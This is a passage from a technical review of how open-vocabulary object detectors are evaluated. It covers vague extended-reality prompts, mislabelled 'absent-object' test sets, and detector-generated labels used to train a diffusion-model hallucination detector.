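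A detector judged only by how many objects it mislabels can score well by making few or no predictions. One conventional detector in the study mislabelled 28 unlisted objects in the second stage, but it found 0.0% of all unlisted objects, and Li and colleagues warn that such models make very few predictions. The same problem arises with absent objects, where a detector that never draws a box has a false positive rate of zero.

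### Vague requests in extended reality

People using extended reality, such as augmented-reality headsets, may ask for things in their own words. Lin, Xiu and Gorlatova (2026), in *User Prompting Strategies and Prompt Enhancement Methods for Open-Set Object Detection*, studied how such wording affects the detectors Grounding DINO and YOLOE. They chose 264 augmented-reality pictures of rooms such as offices and bedrooms, and marked a target in each. GPT-5 then wrote four kinds of prompt for each target. For a water bottle, these included "black water bottle", a long description of its cap and handle, and an indirect request such as "I'm thirsty".

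The table gives the average overlap (IoU) between the annotated box and the predicted box that covers most of it, and the average confidence score.

| Prompt | Grounding DINO, overlap | Grounding DINO, confidence | YOLOE, overlap | YOLOE, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Standard | 86.9% | 82.9% | 63.1% | 47.9% |
| Over-detailed | 59.5% | 69.4% | 70.2% | 56.1% |
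| Indirect | 35.8% | 44.6% | 9.6% | 8.6% |

Confidence moved in the same direction as overlap when prompts became indirect, which is encouraging, but it was a weaker warning when prompts became too detailed. In that case, Grounding DINO's overlap fell by 27 points but its confidence fell by only 13, so a threshold that works for short prompts may let through more misplaced boxes when users describe an object at length. These figures don't measure calibration, however, because overlap isn't the share of correct answers.

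YOLOE's improvement with long prompts may partly come from how Lin and colleagues scored the boxes. The detector returns many candidate boxes for such prompts, and the score uses only the one that best covers the target. Extra boxes therefore don't lower the score, even though a user looking through a headset would see them all.

Grounding DINO's overlap rose from 35.8% to 91.0% when a multimodal model first looked at the picture and turned the indirect request into a category name. But the target was in every picture, and the instructions told the rewriting model to give its best guess if it was uncertain. If someone says "I'm thirsty" in a room without a bottle, the model may still answer "bottle". That would turn a vague request, which sometimes produced no detection at all, into a clear prompt for an absent object, which Grounding DINO handles badly. Lin and colleagues didn't test this,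 and their study involved no real users.

### Test pictures that contain the "absent" object

A developer would want to measure a detector's false detections before installing it, but errors in the test set can distort the result. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used test set of 1,852 pictures that should contain none of the classes a detector was trained to find, and found at least one object from those classes in 104 of them. For example, some pictures contained cars, so correctly detecting a car counted as a false positive.

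These objects made up 12.75% of everything detected by models trained on Pascal VOC, and 13.77% for models trained on the driving dataset BDD100K. Wu and colleagues also measured the false positive rate at a threshold that keeps 95% of correct detections. The faulty pictures had raised that rate by 9.85 percentage points for the Pascal VOC models and 5.58 points for the BDD100K models.

Treating a picture as empty when it contains objects from the listed classes penalises good detectors most. If the picture contains n such objects and the detector finds each with probability α, then on average α × n correct detections are counted as false positives. With 100 such objects, a detector that finds 90% of them appears to make 90 false detections, while one that finds 40% appears to make 40.

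Pictures wrongly labeled as lacking an object matter even more when the target rate of false boxes is low. Suppose 1% of the absent-object prompts in a test name something that is in the picture, and a detector finds 80% of those objects. Its correct boxes alone would then count as at least 0.008 false boxes per prompt. A limit of 0.01 would leave at most 0.002 for real errors. LVIS should have fewer of these labeling mistakes because annotators confirmed its negatives, but even a small share would affect a measurement at 0.01.

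The pictures that researchers use to set the threshold can have the opposite fault. In the older test, some contained unlisted animals, such as camels and penguins. If the detector called a camel a horse and a filter rejected the box, the rejection counted as a mistake. To keep 95% of the supposedly correct boxes, researchers had to loosen the filter, which let more false boxes through. Wu and colleagues estimate that 8.69% of Pascal VOC pictures and 16.52% of BDD100K pictures contain at least one unlisted object.

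All these estimates depend on detectors, because Wu and colleagues used a trained model to look for the misplaced objects. They also used a detector, YOLOE, to build their replacement test sets. They prompted it with the listed class names and discarded any picture in which it reported one of them with a score of at least 0.25. The procedure also includes an optional manual check. The filter removes pictures that contain cars, but it also removes pictures in which YOLOE falsely reports a car, and similar detectors are most likely to make false detections on those. A YOLO model trained on driving scenes drew 701 boxes on 1,000 of the new pictures, and that number could be too low because of the filtering. COCO-FP has the opposite bias, since it kept only pictures in which a detector had reported an object that wasn't there.

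### When a false detection becomes a label

Researchers also use open-vocabulary detectors to label images for training other models, so a false detection becomes a false label. Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) use OWLv2 this way in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, aiming to stop an image generator early when it is about to leave out something the user asked for.

Researchers generated nearly 45,000 pictures from 4,100 prompts, each naming up to seven objects, and used the object detector OWLv2 to label which of the requested objects appeared. They then trained a network to predict these labels from the half-finished picture. If the network predicts that an object will be missing, the generator starts again from different random noise. The paper reports no human check of OWLv2's labels.

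In this task, the detector is often asked for objects that are absent. When the prompt named four objects, the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 included all of them in only 27% of pictures, by OWLv2's count. If a picture of a dog on a bench has no pizza but OWLv2 mistakes a plate for one, the label will wrongly mark the pizza as present, and the network may learn to accept such pictures.

Betti and colleagues also used an open-vocabulary detector, apparently OWLv2 again, to evaluate the finished system. On prompts for five objects, the share of pictures in which the detector found at least four of them rose from 11.7% to 19.5%. If OWLv2 repeated a false "pizza" detection in the test, it would count as a success, so the evaluation can't reveal errors that the network learned from the detector.

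An example with invented numbers shows how this could exaggerate a gain. Suppose 10 of every 100 pictures contain everything requested and another 30 lack exactly one object. If the detector falsely reports the missing object in a tenth of those 30, it counts 13 pictures as complete. If a network then learns the detector's labels perfectly and doubles the measured share to 26%, the true share rises from 10% to only 20%, so 3 of the 13 points gained aren't real.

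Missed objects also produce false labels. If a detector finds each present object 90% of the time, independently, it finds all four objects in only 66% of complete pictures and wrongly labels the rest incomplete. From these labels, the network would learn to restart the generator when nothing was wrong.

Judging by the SAM 3 test of whether an object is present, OWLv2 is a better choice for this work than Grounding DINO or LLMDet. Its errors might also largely cancel out when researchers compare two generators that didn't learn from its labels. That is less likely here, because one of the systems compared did learn from them and the others did not. Having people check a sample of the finished pictures would show how much of the gain is real.

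Such a sample has to cover each class, because a detector's errors can be concentrated in a few of them. For each object, *DASH* checked ten pictures that OWLv2 had judged not to contain it. Most objects had no errors, and the mistakes came mainly from a few classes. OWLv2 missed very small mountain bikes, but it also missed pots and taps in plain view. In some cases the class name was ambiguous. In one dataset, "glasses" meant eyewear, but the pictures often showed drinking glasses. A random check of the whole collection could therefore find a low average error rate and still miss a class in which many labels are wrong.
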